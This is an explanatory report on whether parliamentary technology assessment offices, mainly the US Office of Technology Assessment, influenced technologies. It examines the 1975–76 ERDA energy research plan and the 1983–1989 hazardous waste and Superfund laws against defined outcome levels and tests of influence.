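# Did technology assessment offices ever steer a technology?

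## What technology assessment is, and what would count as steering

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and of the options open to decision-makers, done to inform their choices. Most public offices that do this work serve a parliament. Since the 1970s they have studied subjects including nuclear power, genetic testing, missile defence and road pricing.

Technology assessment starts with more basic questions than engineering does. Someone planning a bridge asks how to build it, while an assessor first asks whether anyone needs a crossing there and whether a ferry would do. The example comes from a book by the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute that published the results of a joint project by European assessment bodies. The book firmly distinguishes advising from shaping, in that assessors supply knowledge to the people who shape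 a technology but do not shape it themselves.

The Americans who founded the first such office drew a similar line. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (Hahn and Chalk, 1972), a briefing for members of the US Congress, described assessment as a balanced analysis of all the significant consequences of an innovation, including the indirect and delayed ones. Under this definition, an assessment covers more than bad effects, does not rule on whether anyone should use the technology, and is not meant to slow it down. This makes the office's influence hard to judge, because an office that issues no verdicts can change a technology only through somebody else's decision.

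### A legislature without its own experts

The idea took hold in Congress during the 1960s. Federal spending on research had grown fast, and members felt that they lacked the president's access to expertise. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had thought it up and would spend its money. Members also worried about the side effects of technology, above all on the environment. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, shared both concerns, and in 1967 he introduced a first bill for a technology assessment board. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, concluded from the hearings and debates that the wish for advice independent of the president did more to create the office than the concern about side effects.

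That wish became urgent because of disputes over a system for shooting down missiles and the supersonic transport, a federally funded airliner that would fly faster than sound. Opponents of the airliner tried to forecast its consequences, while its supporters generally had more expertise to call on. According to Kellman's *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers* (1974), both sides therefore looked for more experts, and members of Congress had to judge technical arguments that they were not equipped to judge. Some of President Richard Nixon's science advisers spoke against both programmes before Congress, and he abolished their committee in January 1973.

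Congress ended the airliner's funding in 1971, before one had flown, and it had no assessment office at the time. When such an office claims credit for a similar decision, the legislature might have made the same decision without it.

Larry Ruff, an economist, opposed Daddario's proposal. He told Daddario's subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of a technology, even in hindsight, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Critics in industry called the proposal "technology arrestment", and other members of Congress feared it would weaken their own authority. In response, Daddario denied any plan to regulate, and when the bill reached the House floor in February 1972, its managers promised that the new office would make no policy. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, presented it as help for a Congress "outmanned and outgunned"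 by the executive agencies.

The House still wanted tighter control. The bill would have let the president appoint four members of the governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, concluded from the number of seats that the president would control the board, and the House accepted his amendment to fill it with members of Congress. The bill then passed by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided. The founders had repeatedly promised that the office would not steer anything in order to get the bill passed.

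### How Congress built OTA

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the U.S. Congress's new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a board of six senators and six representatives. Each chamber's members were split evenly between the majority and minority parties, so neither party could outvote the other. The board appointed a director, who served a six-year term and sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress.

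The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not. Federal agencies had to give OTA information when it asked, but the Act barred OTA from running its own laboratories.

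Congress already had two research bodies. The General Accounting Office mainly evaluated programmes that were under way, and the Congressional Research Service supplied quick information on pending legislation. *Technology Assessment and Congress*, by the Federation of American Scientists, describes OTA's work as deeper and more technical than that of either. OTA was still a small office. Its staff was legally capped at between 130 and 143 employees from the 1978 budget year onwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and it used outside contractors to fill the gaps. It produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings, before Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

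OTA's reports listed policy options and the consequences of each instead of making a recommendation. John Gibbons, its director from 1979 to 1993, described the job as telling Congress what could be done, but not what should be done. This was a custom, since the Act allowed the board to report a recommendation if a majority agreed, and Hahn and Chalk expected OTA to send its findings to committees "with or without recommendation". But the twelve-member board was split evenly by party, so a majority needed votes from both parties, and the sponsors had given their word in the House debate.

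The board also tightly controlled the choice of topics. Senator Edward Kennedy, its first chairman, requested OTA's first study, on generic drugs, to settle an argument before his own subcommittee. The board approved it without waiting for the advisory council of outside experts that the Act had created. When Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up his own list of priorities, his overseers disliked it, and he lasted barely a year. According to Kunkle, OTA ended up answering Congress's questions rather than giving it the early warnings Daddario had wanted.

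Working at the request of committee chairs probably both helped and hurt, because a requested study has at least one powerful reader waiting, but committees tend to ask late, once a technology is already causing trouble.

### The European offices

European parliaments took up the idea from the 1980s on and adapted it to their needs. Britain set up the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), Germany the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), France a parliamentary office called OPECST, Denmark the Danish Board of Technology, and the Netherlands what is now the Rathenau Institute. The European Parliament has a unit called STOA, and Switzerland and Flanders founded their own bodies. Their purposes differed considerably. According to the Europäische Akademie's survey, POST kept strictly to Parliament's needs, STOA passed members' requests on to outside researchers,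 and the Danish Board had a broader mandate to promote public debate. The Danes, the Dutch and the Swiss involved ordinary citizens the most. One method was the consensus conference, where a panel of lay people questions experts for several days and writes a joint statement.

### Three kinds of impact

In the early 2000s, twelve European institutions, including most of the main assessment bodies, tried to work out what technology assessment had achieved. The European Commission funded the project, called TAMI, and the Europäische Akademie's book contains its results. The project's members defined impact as any change in what the relevant people know, think or do about a technological issue, and sorted it into three kinds.

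Raising knowledge means that politicians or others learn something, such as what a technology can do, who stands to lose from it or which policies are available. Forming attitudes means that the debate shifts, for example when a new question reaches the political agenda or opponents who had stopped talking start again. Initialising action means that people then do something, such as fund a research programme, open a decision to new participants or pass a law. The members identified 21 roles that an assessment can play within these three categories. They warned against reading the categories as successive stages, because even the first meeting between assessors and interested parties can change minds.

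TAMI set out to learn which methods have the most impact but found no general rule. The same method can succeed in one institution and fail in another. Results depend on the office's standing, the state of the political debate, the project's goals and how well it is managed, and the office can't control much of this. Politicians may act on the publicity around a study before it is finished, or quote it selectively to support what they already wanted. Even when they welcome a report, they also hear from many others, including lobbyists.

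The project also drew on older research into how politicians use expert knowledge. Instrumental use, where a decision directly follows a study's findings, is rare. Conceptual use is more common. A politician absorbs a way of seeing the problem, and it affects later decisions in ways that are hard to trace.

The TAMI members concluded from this that it is "much too narrow" to define impact as a change in decisions. This is a fair defence of the offices, since a parliament may reasonably pay for assessments just to inform its members. But a definition that counts any gain in knowledge as impact makes it very hard for an assessment to fail, and it cannot settle whether an office ever altered a technology.

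### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is one of the outside factors on TAMI's list, and it would be a problem even for a perfectly managed office. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold together, because while a technology is young and easy to change, its effects on society are too uncertain to justify interference. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), as do many others.

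His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today everyone can see these problems, but change is difficult, partly because other technologies have grown up around the car and depend on it. There are also political obstacles. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to the groups that form around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it.

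Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and wanted decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. In practice that means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out how much the ability to correct it was worth. Choosing flexibility therefore requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out.

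Croy thought that many technologies fall between the two extremes of the dilemma, because their effects are partly predictable. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, since people had eighty years of experience with cars. If he was right, assessors have a middle period when they can foresee some effects and the design is not yet fixed.

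An assessment's influence also depends on who pays for the technology. The Europäische Akademie expects that influence to be more direct where public money drives an innovation than where the market does, because a government needs a strong reason, such as a likely harm to health, to intervene in the market. The supersonic transport, which was still unfinished, was an easy case by this standard because its funding depended on an annual vote in Congress.

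### Four outcome levels and three tests

In the cases that follow, steering means changing what is researched, built or used, compared with what would have happened without the assessment. Each case gets an outcome level from 0 to 3.

| Level | What the assessment changed | Nearest kind of impact in TAMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the office reported, and no more | Raising knowledge, at most |
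| 1 | The debate | Forming attitudes |
| 2 | A law, budget or official plan | Initialising action |
| 3 | The technology or its use | Initialising action |

TAMI combines the last two levels, but only level 3 is steering in the full sense. The two need to be separated because agencies can leave a law unenforced, and researchers can carry on much as before under a new plan.

The comparison is the harder part because no one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened without the assessment. This report uses three tests instead.

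The first test is whether the assessment came before the change, which is crude but rules out some claims immediately. The second is whether documents show that anyone used the assessment, such as a committee report that cites its figures, a speech, or a clause that copies its wording. A loose resemblance is not enough, because when a report lists five options, whatever a parliament does next will quite likely resemble one of them. A citation can also mislead if the politician had already decided and wanted support. The third test is therefore whether something else could explain the change, such as an accident, a court ruling, an election, a lobbying campaign, falling costs or another body's study.

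These tests will miss some real influence. Conceptual use leaves few traces, and an idea that a senator picked up from a report and used six years later would fail the second test. The tests therefore err towards giving offices too little credit, which seems better than giving them too much, because much of the praise for their work comes from the offices and their friends.

An invented example shows how the tests work. In March a parliament's assessment office publishes a report on delivery drones. It gives noise measurements and lists four options, including a ban on flights between ten at night and six in the morning, except for those carrying medical cargo. In November the parliament passes a ban with the same hours and exception.

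The timing is consistent with the office having influenced the law, since nobody had proposed a ban before March. If a minister had announced the same ban in January, the office could claim no credit for it. The documents also suggest influence, since the committee's report cites the office's noise figures and the clause on medical cargo closely follows the office's wording. But in August a drone had fallen on a playground, and two large cities had then promised their own restrictions, so Parliament would probably have passed some limit on drones that autumn anyway. The accident cannot explain the choice of hours or the medical exception. The assessment therefore reaches level 2 for shaping the law's terms, but gets no credit for the law's existence.

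Establishing level 3 would require flight records. If operators stopped flying at night because of the ban, while hospital deliveries continued under the exception, the assessment changed how people use drones. If operators had already given up night flights because their insurers charged too much, and no hospital used drones, the law did not change drone use and the case stays at level 2.

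## The American energy research plan, 1975–1976

One of OTA's earliest claims to have redirected research concerns energy. In June 1975 a new federal agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), sent Congress a research plan focused on producing more energy. OTA criticised the plan in October for neglecting ways to use less. In April 1976, ERDA made energy conservation one of its top priorities. ERDA used "conservation" mostly to mean efficiency, such as getting the same heat or travel from less fuel.

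Congress created the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) after the oil embargo of 1973–74, when Arab producers stopped selling to the United States. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. According to the Department of Energy's history, ERDA took over 7,222 employees and the government's main research programmes on every form of energy. The same law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had promoted nuclear power for twenty years and where many of these employees had worked.

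A second law, dated 31 December 1974, required ERDA to produce a national plan by 30 June 1975 and to revise it every year. Each revision was a decision point, a scheduled choice at which an assessment can be used, so ERDA would soon have a chance to answer its critics.

### How OTA examined the first plan

Early in 1975 Representative Olin Teague, who chaired OTA's board, and Senator Henry Jackson, who chaired the Senate's interior committee, asked OTA to examine ERDA's research. OTA started with the budget, gathering specialists in February and publishing *An analysis identifying issues in the fiscal year 1976 ERDA budget* in March. The analysis already covered conservation.

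When the plan arrived, OTA set up five task groups, which began week-long meetings in early July. They covered fossil fuels, nuclear power, solar and other advanced sources, conservation, and environment and health. Emilio Daddario, OTA's first director, described the method a year later at hearings that the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs published as *ERDA Long-Range Plan and Program* (1976). The groups' members came from energy companies, manufacturers, utilities, universities, environmental groups and professional societies. A sixth panel, which included the five chairmen, considered the plan as a whole, and three universities supplied research. The panels identified 99 issues, 18 of them on conservation. OTA finished the work in September and published it in October.

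John Gibbons, then at the University of Tennessee, chaired the conservation group. He had run the federal government's Office of Energy Conservation until September 1974 and later became OTA's director. OTA had picked a chairman who knew the subject well and very probably thought conservation deserved more money.

In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Analysis of the ERDA plan and program*, the panels called the plan a "significant milestone" but found two main faults. ERDA was developing technologies without looking broadly enough at energy problems, and it favoured supply over reducing demand. The panels considered both faults departures from what Congress had ordered. Supply programmes outweighed conservation by 49 to 1, which matches the share of about two percent for conservation given in an Environmental Law Reporter article on the dispute, *The Office of Technology Assessment Says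 ERDA's National Energy Plan Slights Energy* (1976). Only about half of that share went on saving energy at the point of use.

In one of its issue papers, the conservation panel pointed out that ERDA called conservation "crucial" but did not fund it accordingly. Another dealt with homes and offices, where existing methods could already cut energy use by 20 to 30 percent and pay for themselves. But builders usually chose whatever was cheapest to build, even if it was expensive to run, and outdated building codes and resistance from industry and consumers were further obstacles. New technology alone would not remove these obstacles, so OTA wanted ERDA to study them too.

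ERDA saw its job as developing efficient technology and left curbing demand to the Federal Energy Administration. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the law could support either side. OTA was therefore arguing for one view of ERDA's purpose, and its report reads more like a judgment than like the lists of options the office later became known for.

### What ERDA changed

ERDA sent Congress its second plan, *A National Plan for Energy Research, Development, and Demonstration* (1976), on 15 April 1976. The plan ranked conservation equal with the most important supply options, which included coal, conventional reactors and the breeder reactor. ERDA called this higher priority for conservation "the major revision" and wrote that the plan otherwise differed little from the first.

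ERDA wrote that the new plan "reflects the OTA comments and criticisms", and named the priority of conservation among the parts affected. This is direct evidence that the agency used the assessment. But in the same sentence ERDA also credited comments made at hearings of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advised the president. On the next page it said its own public consultation had also helped change the priority of conservation.

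The Office of Technology Assessment (1976) gave a simpler account in its annual report, telling Congress that ERDA's administrator had cited OTA's analyses at a press conference as a basis for giving conservation research more priority. OTA was writing for the people who decided its budget, and it did not mention CEQ in this connection. The plan confirms the substance of OTA's claim, though ERDA also had some reason to give credit to a congressional office, since Congress funded ERDA too.

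In February 1976, OTA compared early drafts of ERDA's second plan with the first to see how far ERDA had responded. The *Comparative analysis of the 1976 ERDA plan and program*, published in May, reported progress on both of the main faults. ERDA had ranked conservation higher and was doing more about the social, economic and environmental obstacles that could keep a working technology out of use.

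Gibbons was less satisfied with the money. He told the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs in July that conservation would get 3.8 percent of the energy research budget requested for 1977, against 3 percent for 1976. Those figures included work on storing and delivering energy. When Senator Floyd Haskell asked for the share without that work, Gibbons put it at about 2 percent. He also complained that the programme concentrated on savings before 1985, supported little research on more ambitious ideas, and had no clear overall strategy.

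ERDA's response to the other panels was mixed. It planned to spend $82 million on nuclear waste disposal in 1977, up from $15 million, after OTA had asked for more effort there. It also lowered its forecast for liquid fuel made from coal, which OTA had thought unrealistic. But it dropped its programme on the molten-salt breeder, an alternative reactor design, although OTA's nuclear panel had wanted more work on it. OTA had also found the training of environmental and health researchers totally inadequate, and the 1977 budget cut it by almost 40 percent.

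### Whether the money followed

The new ranking did not commit the government to any spending. ERDA stated in the plan that national research priorities were not the same as federal funding priorities, partly because private companies might do some of the work better. It added that the private sector had the main responsibility for conservation.

The White House had insisted on that last point. According to a staff memo of 10 August 1976, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Energy* (1976), ERDA had wanted in March or April to claim "a very large role" for the government in developing conservation technology. After considerable discussions, according to the memo, ERDA agreed to make clear that the primary responsibility rested with industry. So while OTA was helping to raise conservation's rank, the president's staff were limiting the government's role in it.

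The two sides had already been arguing about money for months. A White House budget office briefing book from November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *FY 1977* (1975), contains the competing figures for conservation research.

| Budget year | Stage | Conservation research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Actual | 31 |
| 1976 | President's budget, February 1975 | 42 |
| 1976 | Estimate in November 1975 | 72 |
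| 1977 | ERDA's request, 30 September 1975 | 235 |
| 1977 | ERDA's revised request | 224 |
| 1977 | Budget office's recommendation, November 1975 | 99 |

The budget office doubted that ERDA could manage a programme three times the size, and it wanted better evidence that the government needed to do the research. It proposed spending the increase on advanced car engines and energy storage. It also considered holding the programme at $72 million, but warned that supporters in Congress would regard this as "totally unrealistic". The office's paper on conservation refers to strong congressional interest and does not mention OTA.

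According to a draft CEQ assessment in the same file as the August memo, Ford's final request raised conservation research by 64 percent over 1976. Conservation still made up only 4 percent of ERDA's programme and received 6 percent of the agency's total increase. ERDA estimated that conservation would supply 22 percent of the energy benefits expected from new technology in 2000. CEQ was careful with this comparison because large savings might come without federal research, but it still thought the effort looked small.

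Congress then added $40 million to the president's request. Senator Dale Bumpers, who chaired the July hearings, said that his committee had increased funding for conservation by more than for any other ERDA programme. Funding for conservation research in 1977 was therefore probably more than three times its 1975 level, though it had started from almost nothing.

Combined federal research funding for the main energy technologies peaked in 1979 and then fell steadily until the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. In April 1981 the Federation of American Scientists protested against a proposal by President Ronald Reagan's administration to cut the whole federal conservation budget by 78 percent, from about $1 billion to about $200 million. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that for 1983 the administration proposed about $200 million for research on solar energy,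 conservation and fossil fuels combined, down from $2.3 billion in 1981.

These totals cover much more than the programme that OTA had criticised, and the Reagan figures are proposals, so they show the direction of the cuts but not their exact size. Nuclear reactor research escaped major cuts in the early 1980s. GAO later found little sign that private companies had replaced the lost federal money, as the Ford White House had expected industry to do for conservation. A top ranking in 1976 evidently did little to protect the programme once the government changed its view of energy research.

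### Other reasons for the change

ERDA had several reasons to raise conservation's rank apart from OTA's report. The law of December 1974 already required it to make conservation a primary consideration in designing and carrying out its programme, so OTA was asking for something Congress had already ordered. But ERDA had produced its first plan under the same law and still given conservation very little weight, so somebody probably had to point this out.

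Others besides OTA pressed ERDA to give conservation more emphasis. The same law instructed CEQ to review the attention ERDA gave to conservation, and CEQ held public hearings in September 1975, a month before OTA's report came out. Witnesses questioned conservation's low priority and small budget. People who attended ERDA's own meetings in Atlanta and Seattle that autumn also asked for more emphasis on conservation. In December Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which ERDA said had major implications for its plan, especially on conservation.

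Rising oil imports also favored conservation. Bumpers told the July hearings that imports had met 33 percent of the country's crude oil needs before the embargo and now met about 40 percent. Better insulation or more efficient cars could help sooner than new sources of energy, which would take many years to develop. CEQ thought this was one of the chief reasons for the new ranking, since few of the major new supply technologies could produce much energy by 1985.

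The date that fits OTA's claim least well is 30 September 1975, when ERDA asked for a much larger conservation programme, at $235 million. OTA had not yet published its report, though ERDA's managers may have heard what its panels were going to write, because the panels had been meeting since July and OTA had already raised questions about conservation in March. In the letter accompanying the request, Robert Fri, ERDA's deputy administrator, complained that the budget office's target left no room for growth in key conservation programmes. ERDA wanted more money for nearly everything that autumn, but conservation was among the programmes with the steepest increases.

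Without OTA, ERDA would probably have ranked conservation higher in 1976 anyway, or soon afterwards. OTA added a detailed case, with an easily quoted ratio, when the agency had to rewrite its plan. ERDA acknowledged in print that it had used this case, so the assessment reaches outcome level 2 as one of several causes of a change in an official plan. It does not reach level 3. Conservation research grew for a few years, but the budget papers link that growth to ERDA's own ambitions and pressure from Congress, and contain no sign that OTA's report decided which projects went ahead.

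## Hazardous waste clean-up in the United States, 1983–1989

The evidence on hazardous waste is better than in the energy case in one respect, because federal auditors reviewed the government's clean-up decisions and counted the methods it had chosen.

Between 1983 and 1989 OTA repeatedly told Congress that burying toxic waste would lead to costs later, and that the country should treat or destroy much more of it. Congress moved the law in that direction twice, in 1984 for waste that industry was still producing and in 1986 for old dumps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to carry out both laws.

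The 1984 law amended the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which regulates new waste. The 1986 law amended Superfund, a programme to clean up abandoned sites. Congress created Superfund in 1980 with $1.6 billion for its first five years. The best-known of these sites was Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried chemicals leaked from their drums and residents had to leave their homes.

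### Burying waste or destroying it

Containment is meant to keep the waste in one place without changing it. Engineers can cover a site with a cap that keeps rain out, or surround it with a slurry wall, a trench filled with clay that water can hardly pass through. They can also dig up the waste and take it to a landfill. Treatment changes the waste, for example by burning it, letting bacteria break it down or using a chemical reaction to make it less toxic. The General Accounting Office's *Hazardous Waste* (1986), an audit of Superfund, also counts solidification as treatment. Solidification means mixing the waste with a binding agent so that it can't easily move.

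Containment is fairly cheap to build but needs maintenance for decades, while treatment usually costs much more at the start and little or nothing later. A director at a large disposal company put the price of burial at one to three cents a pound, against fifteen to twenty cents for incineration and up to sixty for chemical treatment. Ottinger (1985) repeats these prices in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984* to explain why industry had avoided treatment.

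### The 1983 study and the 1984 law

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested the Office of Technology Assessment's first study of hazardous waste, which took three years. *Technologies and Management Strategies for Hazardous Waste Control* (1983) gave Congress four options besides keeping the current programme: tighten the existing rules, use market incentives, regulate wastes according to how dangerous they were, or bring the scattered federal programmes closer together.

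OTA also estimated that the country produced about 250 million tonnes of hazardous waste a year, more than six times EPA's figure at the time. EPA later confirmed the higher number. At least 80 percent of the regulated waste went into the land. OTA calculated that cleaning up a contaminated site and compensating the victims cost ten to a hundred times more than containing the waste properly to begin with.

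OTA began advising Congress before the report came out. In April and June 1982 it testified to House and Senate committees about an exemption that let small producers dispose of up to 1,000 kilograms of waste a month without regulation, and in July it released a staff memorandum on the subject. By March 1983 every bill to renew the waste law dealt with the exemption. A House science subcommittee then held hearings on waste disposal, and a witness supplied a summary of OTA's findings on alternatives to burial at the subcommittee's request, according to the extract on Blackwell's page for *Hazardous Waste Disposal*.

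In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress lowered the threshold for regulating small producers of hazardous waste to 100 kilograms a month, which brought more than 130,000 businesses under the rules. It also banned bulk liquids from landfills and required double liners under new ones. EPA had to review the listed hazardous wastes in three batches, with deadlines in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. The law included clauses, which EPA's staff called "hammers", that would automatically restrict burying those wastes if the agency missed a deadline.

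John Gibbons, director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), wrote in the foreword to its report *Serious Reduction of Hazardous Waste* (1986) that Congress had made "substantial use" of the 1983 analysis in the amendments. His claim has some weight because members of Congress could have contradicted it, but he did not name a clause that came from OTA.

Richard Ottinger was well placed to judge, because he sat on the House committee that had requested the study and wrote his article soon after leaving Congress. He used OTA's figures to show how large the problem was, but attributed the law's passage to politics. Anne Burford had resigned as head of EPA in March 1983 while six House subcommittees were investigating her agency, and Congress no longer trusted EPA to write strict rules on its own. Love Canal had frightened the public, and the White House had hinted that it would welcome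 a toxic waste bill before the 1984 election. House staff told Ottinger they doubted the bill would have got through the Senate and the White House if President Reagan had not tried to give Burford another environmental post that summer.

EPA gave a different account when Reagan signed the law. It stated that many of the amendments matched work it already had under way, including controls on small producers and a ban on wastes that could not be safely put in the ground. EPA had an obvious motive to say this because its reputation was so poor.

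The scandal explains the deadlines and the hammers better than the preference for treatment, since a Congress that was merely angry with EPA could have just demanded better landfills. But the preference for treatment had sources besides OTA. The National Academy of Sciences had also concluded that every hazardous waste could be dealt with by some technology. The Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, whose member companies stood to gain from a move away from landfills, was making the same case, and Ottinger took many of his figures from a lecture the council distributed.

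The evidence that OTA shaped the 1984 law is therefore thin. It consists of timely testimony on relevant subjects, a subcommittee's request for the findings, and OTA's own claim. The evidence is strongest for the small producers' exemption, because OTA had examined it in depth and briefed both chambers while they were working on the bills.

### What a temporary clean-up costs

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) turned to old dumps in *Superfund Strategy*, published in April 1985 as Congress was debating whether to renew the programme. EPA expected about 2,000 sites to need a federal clean-up. OTA thought 10,000 was more realistic, and that the work could take 50 years and cost Superfund $100 billion. It defined a permanent clean-up as one that used treatment, instead of containment, to minimise the chance of further trouble from the same site or the same waste.

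Companies dumped over 30 million gallons of liquid waste at the Stringfellow Acid Pits in California between 1956 and 1972, on bedrock that geologists wrongly believed to be watertight. The estimated cost of removing all the contaminated material was $3.4 million in 1977. Two years later the estimate was four times higher, and a state agency chose a cheaper plan based on containment. By 1985 the authorities had spent about $15 million, contaminated groundwater was still spreading, and the state put the cost of a permanent clean-up at $65 million. One of the landfills that had taken Stringfellow's waste was also leaking.

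OTA generalised from such cases using what it called the impermanence factor. In its simplest form, this is the cost of one temporary clean-up divided by the cost of the one before it, averaged over all sites. If the factor is 0.5, a clean-up costing $10 million leads to a second costing $5 million, a third costing $2.5 million, and so on. The total approaches $10 million ÷ (1 − 0.5), or $20 million. At 0.7 the total approaches $33 million, and at 1 or above it grows without limit.

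OTA used the factor to compare two strategies for about 10,500 sites, a fifth of which needed their groundwater cleaned.

- The interim strategy resembled EPA's existing practice. Each temporary clean-up cost $6 million, or $12 million with groundwater, and led to further costs according to the impermanence factor.
- The two-part strategy started with a quick response at each site, costing $1 million, or $3 million with groundwater. Nine sites in ten later received a permanent clean-up for $24 million, or $60 million with groundwater.

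In this scenario, the two-part strategy finished sooner if the factor was above 0.25 and cost less if it was above 0.73. OTA believed the true factor was "at least 0.5 to 0.7" and concluded that its strategy would save time and probably money.

The saving in time follows from the model, but the saving in money is doubtful. At a factor between 0.5 and 0.7, which is below the break-even point, OTA's own assumptions give roughly $14 million to $24 million a site for the interim strategy, against about $30 million for the two-part strategy. Treatment would save money only if temporary clean-ups turned out worse than that range. There were still good reasons to prefer treatment, since these sums leave out the harm that leaks do in the meantime.

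OTA proposed that, for up to 15 years, EPA should cover sites, store waste safely above ground and stop the contamination from spreading. During that time, EPA would permanently treat only the most threatening sites, while the government set clean-up standards, trained specialists and tested new methods. OTA warned that it made little sense to spend large sums before the standards and technologies existed.

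### EPA changes its policy first

In May 1985, a month after OTA's report, EPA announced that it would choose treatment, reuse or recycling over land disposal "to the greatest extent practicable". The General Accounting Office examined all 121 clean-up decisions EPA had issued by the end of September 1985 and found that 27 included permanent treatment.

| Budget year | Decisions with permanent treatment | All clean-up decisions | Share with treatment (rounded) |
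|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 1983 | 2 | 13 | 15% |
| 1984 | 8 | 38 | 21% |
| 1985 | 17 | 66 | 26% |
| All four years | 27 | 121 | 22% |

EPA's choices of treatment rose from 2 to 17, but it was also making five times as many decisions. If treatment had kept its 1984 share, EPA would have chosen it about 14 times in 1985. The count also depends on how treatment is defined, because six of the 27 decisions used solidification or a similar method, which OTA had listed under containment.

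A bigger change was in how much clean-up plans relied on treatment. Before 1985 it was usually a small part of the plan. At the Old Inger site in Louisiana, for example, it accounted for about $620,000 of a $3.2 million clean-up. In 1985 EPA decided to spend almost $58 million on burning waste oil and wastewater at Bridgeport, New Jersey, although cheaper remedies were available. But these were still plans, and by the middle of 1986 EPA had completed work at only 15 of its 888 priority sites.

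The increase began before Congress passed the 1986 law, so the law cannot have caused it directly. An EPA official told GAO that the agency had chosen treatment more often because of its new policy and because it expected Congress to require a preference for treatment. GAO also pointed to the 1984 amendments. They did not apply to Superfund, but the programme's deputy director said EPA had adopted their provisions anyway.

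OTA's report was one of several warnings that year. In January, EPA had estimated that most landfills would probably start failing soon after 50 years. In April, a House committee published a survey in which 87 percent of the landfills that had received Superfund waste were in unacceptable condition. EPA also stated, in the same memo as the new policy, that several major landfills could no longer take waste from Superfund sites, so it had reason to look for alternatives even without OTA's report. GAO cited the report as evidence against containment but did not name it as a cause of the new policy.

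Even after the change, cost limited the use of treatment. EPA had considered treatment in another 49 decisions and rejected it, in 34 cases because it cost too much and in 25 because the method was unproven, including some for both reasons. Its rules had defined a cost-effective remedy as the cheapest one that was feasible, reliable and safe enough, without counting the cost of repeating a clean-up that failed. In November 1985 EPA made cost one factor among several.

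How Superfund split costs added to the problem. States paid 10 percent of construction costs at most sites but all later maintenance costs, so they tended to want permanent remedies. EPA, which paid most of the construction costs, generally preferred containment.

At the Beacon Heights landfill in Connecticut, EPA chose containment at $17.4 million over incineration at $64 million. By OTA's method, incineration would have been cheaper only if the impermanence factor were above about 0.73. At the Whitehouse oil pits in Florida, the choice was between $3 million and at least $87 million, and the factor would have had to exceed 0.96. OTA had made a good case for counting future costs, but doing so would not have favoured treatment at every site.

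### The preference in the 1986 law

Representative James Florio of New Jersey, whose subcommittee handled Superfund, had asked GAO for its audit in September 1985. In its covering letter of July 1986, GAO told him that, according to OTA, neither containing waste on site nor moving it to a landfill was an effective permanent remedy. Florio, one of the bill's most important authors, had therefore received OTA's argument before the law passed. But the House and Senate versions both already encouraged permanent treatment when GAO sent the letter, so the idea cannot have come from it.

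Other parts of the legislation resemble OTA's options. OTA had suggested spending $25 million to $50 million a year on developing and testing new clean-up methods, when EPA would have spent no more than about $25 million in Superfund's first five years. Congress considered a $100 million programme for the same purpose. OTA had also proposed federal help for communities that needed technical advice, and the final law provided grants for it. These similarities may reflect OTA's influence, but EPA had started its own programme for testing treatment methods in February 1986, and residents near the sites had been demanding lasting clean-ups for years.

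In the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986, Congress told EPA to prefer treatment that reduced the "toxicity, mobility, or volume" of the waste. Congress seems to have accepted OTA's diagnosis, but it left OTA's two-part timetable out of this preference and emphasized permanent remedies straight away, although OTA had wanted to postpone most of them. Gibbons claimed less for this report than for the 1983 one, writing only that it had informed the public and "assisted Congress in its deliberations".

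The new preference was weaker than the rules of 1984. It had no hammer, and EPA could still choose containment if it gave reasons.

### What EPA did with the preference

Four congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to find out how the new law was working. OTA surveyed over 100 recent clean-up decisions and examined ten of them closely. It reported in *Are We Cleaning Up?* (1988) that EPA was not consistently choosing permanent treatment and still frequently used landfills and containment.

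OTA judged the technical work behind the ten decisions questionable. EPA's regional offices and their contractors had much freedom and worked to different standards. Some considered too few alternatives, relied on false assumptions or made calculation errors. EPA often put recent graduates in charge of projects worth millions of dollars, and staff turnover was so high that they had few experienced colleagues to learn from. The grants for communities were also late, as EPA accepted no applications until April 1988.

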